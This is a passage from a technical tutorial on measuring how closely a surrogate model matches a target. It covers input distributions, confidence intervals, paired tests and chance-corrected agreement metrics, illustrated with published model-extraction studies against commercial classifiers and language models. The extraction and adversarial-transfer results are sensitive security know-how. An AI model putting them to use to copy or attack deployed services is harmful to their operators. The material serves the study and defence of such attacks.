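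Uniform inputs let theorists use geometry to prove results about agreement, because agreement on them equals the share of the input space, by volume, on which the models agree. Dissanayake and Dutta prove one such result for a two-class target in d dimensions, where one class occupies a smooth convex region. If each of n random queries returns the nearest point with the other label, the expected disagreement falls at a rate of n^(−2/(d−1)). At this rate, halving the disagreement takes four times as many queries in 5 dimensions and 1,024 times as many in 21. The theorem doesn't extend to natural data, which might be concentrated where the models still differ.

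### Altered inputs and usage logs

Test agreement poorly predicts how well a surrogate will help an attacker fool the target with altered inputs. Juuti and colleagues trained two surrogates of a traffic-sign classifier, one on images pushed towards other classes and the other on images with randomly shifted colours. The colour surrogate had the higher test score, 62.5% against 47.6%. But when the researchers used the surrogates to craft images meant to make the target predict a particular wrong sign, only 27.5% of the images from the colour surrogate worked, compared with 84.8% from the other.

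Agreement on altered images is closer to what such an attacker needs, but the score then depends on the type and size of the alteration. Adversarial examples create a further problem because they are usually made using the surrogate itself, so each surrogate is tested on a different set of inputs, chosen because that surrogate gets them wrong. A fair comparison of two surrogates needs a common set, such as images with random noise or adversarial examples made using a third model.

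A log of real requests to the target is the best source of inputs for a claim about everyday use. It has the true mix of inputs, including the blurred photographs and irrelevant pictures that a curated test set leaves out. But usually only the operator has such a log, and privacy rules may limit how the operator can use it. The mix also changes over time, so a log from two years ago may not match current requests.

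An operator who uses logs to test a suspected copy should remove the suspect's requests before drawing the sample. The suspect may have built the copy from those queries, and agreement on them proves little about other inputs. If the suspect used unknown accounts, a detector may help identify them. Juuti and colleagues developed one that flags clients whose successive queries form an unnatural pattern, and it caught all the earlier extraction attacks they tried without a false alarm.

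### How far a score carries to other inputs

The available sample often comes from one distribution, D, while the claim about fidelity concerns another, D′. We can bound how much fidelity changes between them without knowing anything about the models. Let B be the set of inputs on which the two models give different labels. This set depends only on the models. Disagreement under D is the probability D(B) that an input from D falls in B, and disagreement under D′ is D′(B).

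The *total variation distance* between D and D′ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of inputs. (The same distance can compare two models' output probabilities on a single input, which is a separate use.) Since B is one such set,

|D′(B) − D(B)| ≤ TV(D, D′)

Fidelity is 1 minus disagreement, so it changes by at most the same amount. If fidelity is 0.98 under D and the distance is 0.10, fidelity under D′ is at least 0.88.

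The second bound uses the ratio of the two densities. Suppose no input is more than M times as likely under D′ as under D, so that p′(x) ≤ M·p(x) everywhere. Adding up both sides over B gives

D′(B) ≤ M · D(B)

If fidelity is 0.98 and M is 3, disagreement under D′ is at most 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, so fidelity under D′ is at least 0.94. This bound can be much stronger than the first, because a ratio of 3 allows a total variation distance of up to 2/3, at which the first bound guarantees a fidelity of only about 0.31.

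The first bound is better when a few inputs are new. If D′ takes 90% of its inputs from D and 10% from a region where D has zero probability, no finite M exists, but the distance is only 0.10. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Renyi Divergence* (2012) describes a family of measures that includes the logarithms of the largest ratio and of the average ratio under D′. The average is useful when a few inputs have huge ratios. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, disagreement under D′ is at most the square root of the product of D(B) and the average ratio. If the average is 1.5, this bound is √(0.02 × 1.5), or about 0.17, so fidelity is at least about 0.83 even if the largest ratio is 100.

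None of these bounds helps if D′ lies entirely outside the support of D (the inputs that D can produce). The total variation distance is then 1, and subtracting it from 0.98 gives a negative number. The ratio has no finite limit, because inputs that are possible under D′ have zero density under D. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) likewise requires, for its own guarantees, that the support of the new distribution lie within that of the old one. No bound can avoid this problem without assumptions about the models, because a surrogate could match a two-class target wherever D has support and give the opposite label everywhere else. Its fidelity would then be 1 under D and 0 under D′. The linear surrogates that matched their target on all natural data but were near chance on Gaussian inputs were a milder case.

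Nobody can calculate the distance or the ratio directly for photographs or text, but one can train a classifier to tell inputs from D and D′ apart. If it is right on 70% of an equal mix of the two, the total variation distance is at least 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, and the first bound guarantees no more than 0.58. If the classifier does no better than guessing, that is some evidence that the distance is small, but not proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

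### Scores by region

It is often more useful to split the inputs into regions and measure fidelity in each. If the regions R₁ to R_K don't overlap and together cover all inputs, then

fidelity under D = Σ D(R_k) · fidelity within R_k

The overall score is the average of the regional scores, weighted by each region's share of the inputs. Suppose the models agree on 60% of night-time photographs, which make up 2% of the inputs, and on 99% of the rest. The overall score is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.99, or 98.2%. Someone who sees only this number can't tell that the surrogate disagrees with its target on 40% of night-time photographs.

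Regional scores also give a closer estimate of fidelity on a new distribution than the general bounds do. If night-time photographs rise to 20% of the inputs, and the photographs within each region stay similar, fidelity becomes 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.99, or 91.2%. The total variation bound guarantees only 80.2%, and the ratio bound 82.2%.

Burger's experiments show how much the choice of region matters when a surrogate explains a single prediction. In the first experiment, the target was a small neural network that separated two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. Burger chose 50 points where the network was almost undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, and fitted a separate logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary, around each. Each surrogate learned from 3,000 points made by adding standard normal noise to the chosen point, and Burger compared it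 with the target on another 4,500 points generated the same way.

To judge the squared disagreements, Burger defined *Target-Model Skill*, which compares the surrogate g with a simpler reference predictor r:

TMS(g; r) = 1 − E[(g(x) − f(x))²] / E[(r(x) − f(x))²]

Here f(x) is the target's probability for one of the two classes, and both averages use the same input distribution. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the target, 0 means the surrogate does no better than the reference, and a negative value means it does worse. The comparison with the reference is necessary because a small squared disagreement is easy to achieve when the target's probabilities barely vary. In this experiment, the reference always returned the target's average probability over the 3,000 training points.

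| Distance from the explained input | Share of comparison points | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The surrogates matched the target model worst near the inputs they were supposed to explain. Squared disagreement there was about twice the average for the whole neighbourhood, and the surrogates improved on a constant answer by only about a quarter. At the explained inputs, the two models' probabilities differed by 0.19 on average. The overall average looks better because nearly four-fifths of the comparison points were in the outer region. Surrogates that Burger trained on soft labels instead of hard ones performed almost the same.

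This gap may differ in size in other cases. Burger tested only points on the target's decision boundary, where its probabilities can change quickly, in a two-dimensional artificial problem. But the weighting problem would get much worse with more features. A standard normal distribution puts about 4.4% of its points within 0.3 of the centre in two dimensions, but only about 1.5 in a billion in ten dimensions. A score over the whole neighbourhood would then contain practically no information about the immediate surroundings of the explained input, so a claim about those surroundings requires sampling them separately.

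### Impossible and unlikely inputs

Scattering points around a real input can also produce inputs that cannot exist. In a second experiment, Burger added Gaussian noise to census records with five numerical features, including age, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. About 73% of the generated records broke a physical constraint, mostly because capital gains or losses were negative. A rate close to this is expected because most people in the data have no capital gains or losses. Noise added to zero is negative half the time, so at least one of the two values becomes negative in 1 − ½ × ½, or 75%, of these cases.

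Preserving the correlations between features didn't reduce constraint violations, which occurred in 73.20% of records with correlated noise and 72.86% with independent noise. But it did make unlikely combinations of values less common. The radius and perimeter of breast tumours almost always rise together, and independent noise produced unusual pairs of these measurements 66.4% of the time, compared with 11.7% for correlated noise. Resampling real records near the original avoided all violations of the physical constraints, because every resampled record had already occurred.

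Impossible inputs can dominate the score if the comparison includes them. Suppose 73% of the comparison inputs are impossible, and the models agree on 99% of those but only 70% of the rest. The overall agreement is then 91%, well above the 70% agreement on inputs that could actually occur. Impossible inputs are legitimate in a test of functional equivalence or robustness, but the claim then has to be about those inputs.

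A third experiment tested whether the inputs used to fit a surrogate affect its agreement with the target on real records. The target was a random forest, and the surrogates came from LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to altered copies of the input. For each of 250 census records, Burger compared the surrogate with the target on the 50 most similar held-out records. The mean squared disagreement was 0.0172 for surrogates fitted to LIME's own samples and 0.0064 for those fitted to resampled real records. Only about 0.2% of LIME's inputs broke physical constraints here, because this set of features did not include capital gains or losses. But a check for unusual records flagged 35.9% of LIME's inputs, compared with 10.1% of real ones. The two procedures differed in several other ways, so the unusual inputs may not have caused the worse agreement.

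Burger also shuffled feature values among the resampled records, which breaks up realistic combinations. Squared disagreements hardly changed, staying between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Yet the surrogate's most influential feature changed for 16% to 20% of the explained records, compared with 8% when Burger only drew a new sample. High fidelity therefore doesn't guarantee that a surrogate's explanation is stable, even on well-chosen inputs.

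### Signs of a badly chosen sample

Four common failures are fairly easy to check for.

| Failure | Usual effect on the score | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs reused from training | Too high | Agreement falls on fresh inputs from the same population |
| Impossible inputs | Too high or too low | Inputs fail simple checks, such as "no negative capital gains" |
| One dominant label | Too high | A surrogate that always gives the commonest label scores nearly as well |
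| Missing rare cases | Too high | Some labels, regions or tree leaves have few or no test inputs |

Reuse can be hard to spot when the inputs are not exact copies. The traffic-sign data that Juuti and colleagues used contain up to 30 photographs of the same physical sign, taken from different distances and angles. A random split would have put photographs of one sign in both the query set and the test set, so the researchers kept all photographs of each sign in the same set. They also tested on images that neither model had seen. The target's own training data are unsuitable because the target has often learned to label them almost perfectly, so it makes few of the mistakes that would distinguish a copy from an independent model of the same task.

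Label agreement can be misleadingly high when one label dominates. Suppose a fraud detector labels 950 of 1,000 payments legitimate and 50 fraudulent. A surrogate that always answers "legitimate" has 95% label agreement. To guard against this, Juuti and colleagues used a *macro-averaged F-score* for the test scores above. For each class, P is the share of the surrogate's uses of the label that match the target's, and Q is the share of the target's uses that the surrogate matches. The class score is 2PQ/(P + Q), and the final score is the plain average over classes. In the fraud example, P is 0.95 and Q is 1 for "legitimate", which gives 0.974. The score for "fraudulent" is 0, so the average is 0.487. The low average is a useful warning, but it doesn't estimate the probability that the two models agree on a random payment, so the F-score should accompany label agreement.

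A random sample can miss rare cases by chance. A tree branch that receives one input in a thousand will get none in about 37% of samples of 1,000. Even if a few inputs reach it, they are too few to measure agreement there reliably. It is better to sample such regions more heavily than they occur, measure agreement in each, and combine the scores, weighting each by the region's true share of inputs. The hospital with the portable scanners could compare its models on 500 images of a rare condition and still give that condition a weight of 0.1% in the overall score.

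## Collecting the labels and estimating the agreement rate

Measuring label agreement means sending the same inputs to both models and counting how often their top labels match. Most of the difficulty is in decisions that must be made before the first query, because a rule chosen after seeing the answers can change the score by several points.

1. Record the target's version and settings, and keep them fixed.
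2. Write down how to treat ties, refusals and labels that only one model uses.
3. Send both models the same inputs with the same preprocessing, and save the raw answers.
4. Count the matches and divide by the number of inputs.
5. Report the rate with an interval, the number of inputs and the rules from step 2.

None of these steps requires true labels, so large samples are cheap. Zhao and colleagues paid $1.20 per thousand queries to the explicit-image filter, and at that price 10,000 target labels cost $12. But without true labels, nobody can tell whether the shared answers are right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of language models judge whether claims were true. On three of their datasets, after correcting for the models' bias towards "yes", they found that between 8% and 37% of the claims accepted by both models in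 a typical pair were false.

### Rules to settle before the first query

Commercial services update their models, sometimes in the middle of an experiment. Suppose the first 6,000 inputs reach one version of the target and the surrogate matches 95% of its labels, while the other 4,000 reach a new version and it matches 91%. The pooled score of 93.4% describes neither version. *GenOS* (2026), a paper on AI code generation, advises freezing or recording the model version, settings, context and tools, and analysing the runs separately if the version changes. If the service doesn't announce its updates, repeating a few hundred early queries at the end may reveal one. (Some targets answer differently each time even without an update, which needs separate treatment.)

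Differences in preprocessing can make a surrogate and its target disagree even if their weights are identical. For example, a service may crop every photograph to a central square before classifying it, while the surrogate receives the whole photograph. Tramèr and colleagues found that Amazon only partly documented how its service converted raw inputs into features. When the conversion is unknown, it is safest to treat it as part of the target and give both models the same raw file.

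Ties are rare with exact probabilities but common with rounded ones. A service that rounds to two decimal places returns 0.50 and 0.50 for classes with probabilities of 0.504 and 0.496. Taking the class that comes first in the list works here too, as long as the rule applies to both models.

Refusals can affect the agreement rate much more. Suppose the target refuses to label 500 of 10,000 images, the surrogate labels everything, and the two agree on 9,310 of the other 9,500. Agreement is 98.0% if we leave out the refusals and 93.1% if we count them as disagreements. The lower figure is appropriate if the surrogate should copy the target's refusals too. A request that fails because of a network error is not a refusal and should be sent again.

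The two models may also use different labels. If the target distinguishes wolves from dogs and the surrogate has only the label "dog", one can count every "wolf" as a disagreement or merge the two labels. If the target labels 300 of 10,000 images "wolf", merging could raise the agreement rate by three percentage points, but the rate would then measure agreement on an easier task.

### The interval and the number of inputs

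Another sample of inputs would give a slightly different score. If the models agree on k of n independently drawn inputs, the estimate of fidelity is p̂ = k/n. Its standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, is about

SE = √( p̂ · (1 − p̂) / n )

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for tests that score each answer 0 or 1, and it also works for matches. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 9,340 matches in 10,000, the standard error is √(0.934 × 0.066 / 10,000), or 0.25 percentage points, so fidelity is 93.4% plus or minus 0.5 points. If we repeated the procedure many times with fresh inputs, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true fidelity. Zhao and colleagues' 95.1% came from 2,000 test images, so its interval is wider, from about 94.2% to 96.0%.

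Hoeffding's inequality helps to choose n in advance. It limits the chance of a large sampling error whatever the true fidelity p is:

Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

To get an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, we set ε to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05. This gives n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 inputs.

That number is conservative. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any fidelity, including the worst case of 50%, where the count of matches varies most, and even there it overstates the chance of a large error. By the standard-error formula, one-point precision takes about 9,600 inputs at 50% fidelity and only 2,400 at 93.4%. The inequality is still useful when someone needs a guarantee instead of an approximation, or when the similarity function gives graded scores between 0 and 1. It can also cover several scores at once. *GenOS* applies it to many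 class frequencies by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among them. Doing the same for ten surrogates takes about 30,000 inputs, which all ten can share.

### Scores near 100%

If the models never disagree in the sample, the standard-error formula wrongly gives an error of zero, even though they might disagree on other inputs. It is better to calculate a limit on the disagreement rate directly. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no disagreements in n inputs is (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once r exceeds about 3/n. So 10,000 matches out of 10,000 are still consistent with a disagreement rate of up to about 0.03%.

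When there are a few disagreements, the *Clopper–Pearson interval* applies the same reasoning in both directions. It excludes any rate that would produce a count at least as high, or at least as low, as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues use it for rates they count without true labels, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that calculates it. For two disagreements in 10,000, the interval runs from roughly 0.002% to 0.07%. Jagielski and colleagues' copy of their largest digit network had two disagreements, and their copies of the smaller ones had none. The intervals overlap so much that this difference is very weak evidence that the largest network was harder to copy.

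Tramèr and colleagues call some of their copies of models on Amazon's and BigML's services "100% equivalent" because they matched their targets on every tested input. But establishing functional equivalence requires either a proof or a test of every possible input, and there are about 10^1888 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. One reproducible disagreement is enough to refute equivalence. If there are none, a larger sample lowers the upper limit on the disagreement rate but never brings it to zero. After three million matches in a row, the rate could still be one per million inputs, and that limit applies only to the distribution the inputs were drawn from.

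### Comparing two surrogates

Suppose surrogates A and B imitate the same target, and we test both on the same 10,000 inputs.

| | B matches the target | B does not match |
|---|---|---|
| A matches the target | 9,160 | 180 |
| A does not match | 120 | 540 |

A scores 93.4% and B scores 92.8%. The 9,700 inputs on which both match or both fail contribute nothing to this lead of 0.6 points. If the surrogates were equally good, each of the other 300 inputs would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √300, or 17.3, so

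z = (180 − 120) / √(180 + 120) ≈ 3.5

Under *McNemar's test*, equally good surrogates would produce a gap this large about once in 1,900 comparisons. The 95% interval for the lead is about 0.3 to 0.9 points.

If we treated the scores as two separate samples, the standard error of the lead would be 0.36 points and z only 1.7, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing helps because the surrogates mostly fail on the same inputs. Miller recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions. By his sample-size formula, a paired test needs about 6,500 inputs to detect a true lead of 0.6 points 80% of the time, if one surrogate succeeds where the other fails as often as happens here. An unpaired test needs about 28,000 inputs for each surrogate.

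The normal approximation gives p-values that are too small when there are few informative inputs. If A alone matches the target on eight inputs and B alone on two, z is 1.9 and the p-value is 0.06, but the exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.11. Chandrahas's software uses the exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 informative inputs.

Testing many surrogates creates another problem, since some pairs will appear to differ by chance. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine language models by accuracy on a test with 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons, he found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. He used *Holm's procedure*, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If A's lead over B had the smallest p-value among 36 comparisons,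 its corrected p-value would be 0.02 and it would remain significant. With twenty surrogates there are 190 pairs, so the corrected value would be 0.10 and the lead would no longer be significant.

### Related inputs and repeated training

The formulas so far assume independent inputs. Twenty photographs of one traffic sign are not independent, because a surrogate that misreads the sign once will probably misread it again. Miller measured the effect on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

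The usual remedy is to *bootstrap* by group. From 500 signs, one draws 500 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. One then includes every photograph of each drawn sign, calculates the agreement, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Chlenski and colleagues resampled whole prompts because their 27,516 text segments came from only 3,270 prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

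For example, suppose the 10,000 inputs are 20 photographs of each of 500 signs, and that matches on the same sign have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the estimated agreement rate grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the interval around 93.4% widens from ±0.5 to ±1.1 percentage points. The sample then gives only about as much precision as 2,100 independent photographs. A paired comparison of two surrogates needs the same correction.

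Even a correct interval of this kind applies only to one trained surrogate. Training usually involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, so a second surrogate built by the same method may score differently. The z of 3.5 is good evidence that surrogate A matches the target better than surrogate B, but not that A's training method is better, because another run of each method might reverse the order.

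A claim about a method therefore needs several training runs. Suppose five runs score 93.4%, 92.1%, 94.0%, 91.8% and 93.2% on the same inputs. The mean is 92.9%, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 points on either side. This interval leaves out the error from sampling the inputs, because all five runs use the same ones. Repeating an evaluation on the same questions measures how much the predictions vary, but not how much the score depends on the choice of questions (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). A bootstrap that resamples both runs and inputs includes both sources of error. Gorbett and colleagues faced a similar problem, because their 498 combinations of model pair and dataset came from only 15 models. They resampled whole models, since treating the combinations as independent would have overstated the evidence.

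### Agreement by class

An overall score can hide a class that the surrogate has barely learned. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations of AI systems, describes work that calculates fidelity separately for each class in imbalanced data, grouping the inputs by either their true labels or the target's predictions. Grouping by the target's predictions needs no true labels. The score for a class is then the share of inputs the target assigns to that class that the surrogate also assigns to it. This share is the Q of the F-score.

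Grouping by true labels instead gives the agreement rate within each actual class. A hospital might use this to find out how often two models agree on patients who really have pneumonia, including those the target misses.

Each class needs its own interval, which is wide for rare classes. If the target labels 80 of 10,000 images "pneumonia" and the surrogate matches 60 of them, agreement for the class is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 64% to 83%. A table of the target's labels against the surrogate's shows which labels the surrogate gave the other 20. If it called all of them "bronchitis", it has probably misplaced the boundary between the two classes, which is easier to fix than errors scattered over ten classes.

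### Spending queries where disagreement is likely

Oversampling helps with rare cases, and it can also save target queries if it focuses on inputs where the models are likely to disagree. The surrogate's confidence is a convenient guide to these inputs, since running the surrogate requires no target queries.

Suppose the surrogate is confident on 90% of a large pool of inputs, where it agrees with the target 99% of the time, and unsure on the other 10%, where it agrees 60% of the time. True fidelity is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 95.1%. With 2,000 random queries, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.95 percentage points on either side of the estimate. If we instead use 1,300 queries on confident inputs and 700 on unsure ones, and weight the two agreement rates by 0.9 and 0.1, the interval shrinks to 0.61 points on either side. A random sample would need about 4,900 queries for the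 same precision.

The weights are essential because unsure inputs make up 35% of the sample instead of 10%, and without weighting, the expected score in this example is 85.4%. In general, each input's weight should be inversely proportional to its chance of selection, and every input in the population must have some chance of being selected. Very small chances are also risky, because a single disagreement with a very large weight can dominate the result.

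Comparing two surrogates can save even more target queries. Where A and B give the same label, both match the target or both fail, so the target's label can't affect the lead. We only need to query the target where A and B give different labels. In the earlier comparison, they differ on the 300 inputs where exactly one matched the target, and on any of the 540 joint failures where they gave different wrong labels, so we need at most 840 queries instead of 10,000. These queries give the exact lead, but not the fidelity of either surrogate.

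### Fidelity against the number of target queries

A single score also leaves out how many target queries it took to build the surrogate. *SoK* recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many each method needs to reach the same fidelity. Zhao and colleagues' results for the explicit-image filter show why this comparison is useful. Before using the target's answers, they trained one surrogate on unlabelled images with SimCLR, which teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same image, and another with a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore noisy images. A third surrogate had no such preparation and learned from randomly chosen queries.

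| Target queries | SimCLR | Denoising autoencoder | No preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 84.05% | 52.00% | 48.50% |
| 720 | 89.85% | 74.95% | 50.85% |
| 1,080 | 91.50% | 84.45% | 50.25% |

SimCLR leads the autoencoder by 7 points at 1,080 queries and by 32 points at 360. The autoencoder needs three times as many queries as SimCLR to reach about 84%. The filter has two classes, so the unprepared surrogate does no better than random guessing at any of these budgets.

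The curves of two methods can also cross. On a traffic-sign service, MoCo, a relative of SimCLR, was the best of Zhao and colleagues' methods at 1,000 and 4,000 queries, but the denoising autoencoder was best at 2,000. A study that tested only one of these query budgets could have found either method best. Some of these changes in rank may come from random variation in training, so each point on a curve should have an interval based on several runs.

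Each budget also needs a newly trained surrogate, and all the surrogates should be tested on the same held-out inputs. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) follow this procedure in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries to a language model. The query count on the horizontal axis should include queries used to choose the surrogate's settings, even if the surrogate never trains on the answers. It should exclude queries used only to measure fidelity, because they play no part in building the surrogate.

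A "query" can mean one request to a service or one evaluation of the target model. Some services return an explanation with each prediction and may run the target hundreds of times to produce it. If each explanation takes 500 runs, 1,000 requests require 500,000 evaluations. *SoK* therefore recommends that studies state whether they count external requests or total evaluations. Requests are the natural unit for a customer who pays by the request, and evaluations for the operator who pays for the computing. A request that carries a batch of 100 inputs should count as 100 queries, since otherwise batching would make an attack appear to use fewer queries without reducing the number of answers it uses.

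Neither count measures how much information an answer contains. In one experiment that *SoK* describes, a surrogate for a digit classifier needed 10 queries to reach 95% accuracy when the target returned gradients, and 1,000 when it returned labels. A gradient shows how the target's output would change with each pixel, so for an image of 784 pixels it contains 784 numbers. A fair plot compares methods that receive the same kind of answer, or at least marks each curve to show whether the target returned labels, probabilities or gradients.

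## Separating copying from the agreement of two accurate models

Two accurate models agree on most inputs because both are right, so even a precise estimate of label agreement on well-chosen inputs does not show that the surrogate learned its answers from the target. Evidence of copying has to come from agreement beyond what the models' accuracy explains, and above all from shared mistakes.

### What the accuracies alone imply

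Let a be the target's accuracy and b the surrogate's. The two models are both right, and therefore agree, on at least a + b − 1 of the inputs. They disagree wherever exactly one of them is right, which happens on at least |a − b| of the inputs. So

a + b − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|

If a + b is less than 1 and there are at least three classes, the lower limit is 0.

Stanton and colleagues illustrate the problem with three independently trained models, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model must agree with the 95% model on between 50% and 60% of inputs, and the 75% model on between 70% and 80%. If the 95% model were the target, the 75% model would always look like a better copy than the 55% model, even though neither was trained to copy it.

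The range narrows as the models improve. Two models that are each 99% accurate agree on at least 98% of inputs, whatever their history.

### How many mistakes the CIFAR-10 surrogate repeats

For the CIFAR-10 surrogate that Jagielski and colleagues built with 4,000 queries, the two models' accuracies are 95.75% (a) and 93.29% (b), and fidelity is 93.99%. Those accuracies alone limit agreement to between 89.04% and 97.54%, so the fidelity is only slightly above the middle of the range.

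A natural point of comparison is a pair of models with the same accuracies whose errors are independent. If their wrong answers are also spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the expected agreement is

e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/9 = 0.8933 + 0.0003 ≈ 89.4%

Chance-corrected agreement expresses the excess over e as a share of the largest excess imaginable. With o as the observed agreement,

(o − e) / (1 − e) = (0.9399 − 0.8936) / (1 − 0.8936) ≈ 0.44

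A fidelity of 94% thus becomes a score of 0.44. The highest score possible with these accuracies is 0.77, because agreement can't exceed 97.54%.

We can also work out the minimum number of the target's mistakes that the surrogate repeats. Out of 10,000 images, the surrogate is right on 9,329 and the two models agree on 9,399. When they agree, they are either both right or both give the same wrong label. They can both be right on at most 9,329 images, so the surrogate repeats at least 9,399 − 9,329 = 70 of the target's 425 mistakes.

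For the upper limit, we split the target's 425 errors into three groups. The surrogate repeats s of them. It corrects 9,329 − (9,399 − s), or s − 70. On the remaining d it gives a different wrong label. Adding these up gives

s + (s − 70) + d = 425, so 2s + d = 495

Since d can't be negative and s is a whole number, s is at most 247. The surrogate therefore repeats between 70 and 247 of the target's 425 errors, or 16% to 58%. With two classes, d would be 0, which is why the earlier calculation for the heart disease and promoter trees gave a single answer.

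These numbers are illustrative and may not describe any one network. For each of five trials, Jagielski and colleagues took the median accuracy of the last 20 saved versions of the surrogate. If a particular surrogate's fidelity were 0.2 points lower at the same accuracy, the limits would be 50 and 237.

Even 70 shared mistakes are evidence of copying only if unconnected models make independent errors. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the classes, the models would share only about three mistakes, so 70 would look like strong evidence.

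### Corrections for accuracy

Researchers have proposed several ways to correct agreement for chance or accuracy. Most use the formula (o − e)/(1 − e), which gives 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but they define o and e differently.

*Cohen's kappa*, which comes from studies of agreement between human raters, uses label agreement as o. To get e, it multiplies the share of inputs that the target assigns to each label by the surrogate's share for that label, then adds up the products. It needs no true labels. But it assumes that unconnected models choose labels without regard to the input, which is never true of two accurate models. If both CIFAR-10 models use all ten labels equally often, e is only 0.1 and kappa is 0.93. A pair with independent errors would still score 0.88. Kappa is more useful when one label dominates. The surrogate that always answers "legitimate"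 has 95% agreement with the fraud detector but a kappa of 0.

*Error consistency* corrects for accuracy. Its o is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, and its e is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Two models that err on the same tenth of the images score a perfect 1 even if they never give the same wrong label. For the CIFAR-10 surrogate, error consistency is somewhere between 0.42 and 0.76. It is highest in the case with the fewest repeated mistakes, where the surrogate errs on all 425 images that the target gets wrong but repeats the target's label on only 70.

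*Min-max normalised disagreement* avoids assumptions about independence by using the accuracy bounds. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define it as

(D − D_min) / (D_max − D_min)

Here D is the observed disagreement, D_min is the difference between the two error rates, and D_max is their sum, capped at 1. Lower values mean closer agreement. The CIFAR-10 surrogate scores (0.0601 − 0.0246)/(0.1096 − 0.0246), or 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as their accuracies allow, which is perfect agreement only if the accuracies are equal. Unconnected models have no fixed score, but if these two models' errors were independent, the score would be 0.96.

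*Agreement where the target errs* is the share of the target's mistakes that the surrogate repeats with the same label. It is the most direct of these measures and requires no assumption about how wrong answers are distributed. But it has no built-in baseline, so a figure of 40% means little until we know how many of the same mistakes a model unconnected to the target would make.

Goel and colleagues' own measure, *CAPA* (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), treats different wrong answers as disagreement and takes the probabilities into account. Write f_c(x) and g_c(x) for the probabilities that the target and the surrogate give to class c, and K for the number of classes. Then

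o = average over inputs of Σ f_c(x)·g_c(x)

e = f̄·ḡ + (1 − f̄)(1 − ḡ)/(K − 1)

The bars denote the average probability that each model gives to the true class. If we drew a label at random from each model's probabilities, o would be the chance that the two labels match. The last term of e spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. Goel and colleagues chose this because they mainly study multiple-choice questions, where the order of the options is arbitrary and "option B" is not a class with its own frequency. When only hard labels are available, each model's top label gets a probability of 1, and CAPA becomes the chance-corrected agreement of 0.44 calculated above. If there are also only two classes, CAPA is the same as error consistency.

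| Measure | CIFAR-10 surrogate | Independent errors | Closest match the accuracies allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 93.99% | 89.4% | 97.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Error consistency | 0.42 to 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Min-max normalised disagreement | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Agreement where the target errs | 16% to 58% | 0.7% | 100% |
| CAPA on hard labels | 0.44 | 0 | 0.77 |

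All of these measures except kappa become unstable as accuracy approaches 100%, because they depend on fewer and fewer errors. Suppose two models each make one mistake on the same 1,000 images. CAPA on hard labels is 1 if they make the same mistake on the same image, and about 0 if they err on different images. Min-max normalised disagreement goes from 0 in the first case to 1 in the second. Kappa changes by only about 0.002 with ten balanced classes, but that is because it barely responds to errors. Using more test images helps, as does using harder inputs, on which the target makes more mistakes.

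### Identical models with a low CAPA

Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can give an exact copy of the target a score of 0, the same score as an unconnected model. For example, suppose the target gives the true class a probability of 0.6 on every input of a two-class task, and the surrogate is an exact copy. Then o is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The average probability of the true class is 0.6 for both models, so e is also 0.52 and CAPA is 0.

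Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA stays below 1 unless the models are fully confident. They accept this because they want two models that are nearly certain of the same answer to score higher than two that are only 80% sure of it. That may be reasonable for comparing language models in general, but it makes CAPA a poor measure of how exact a copy is.

The paper's worked example is an extreme case of this. It has two inputs and two classes, and the true class is class 1 for input 1 and class 2 for input 2.

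| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
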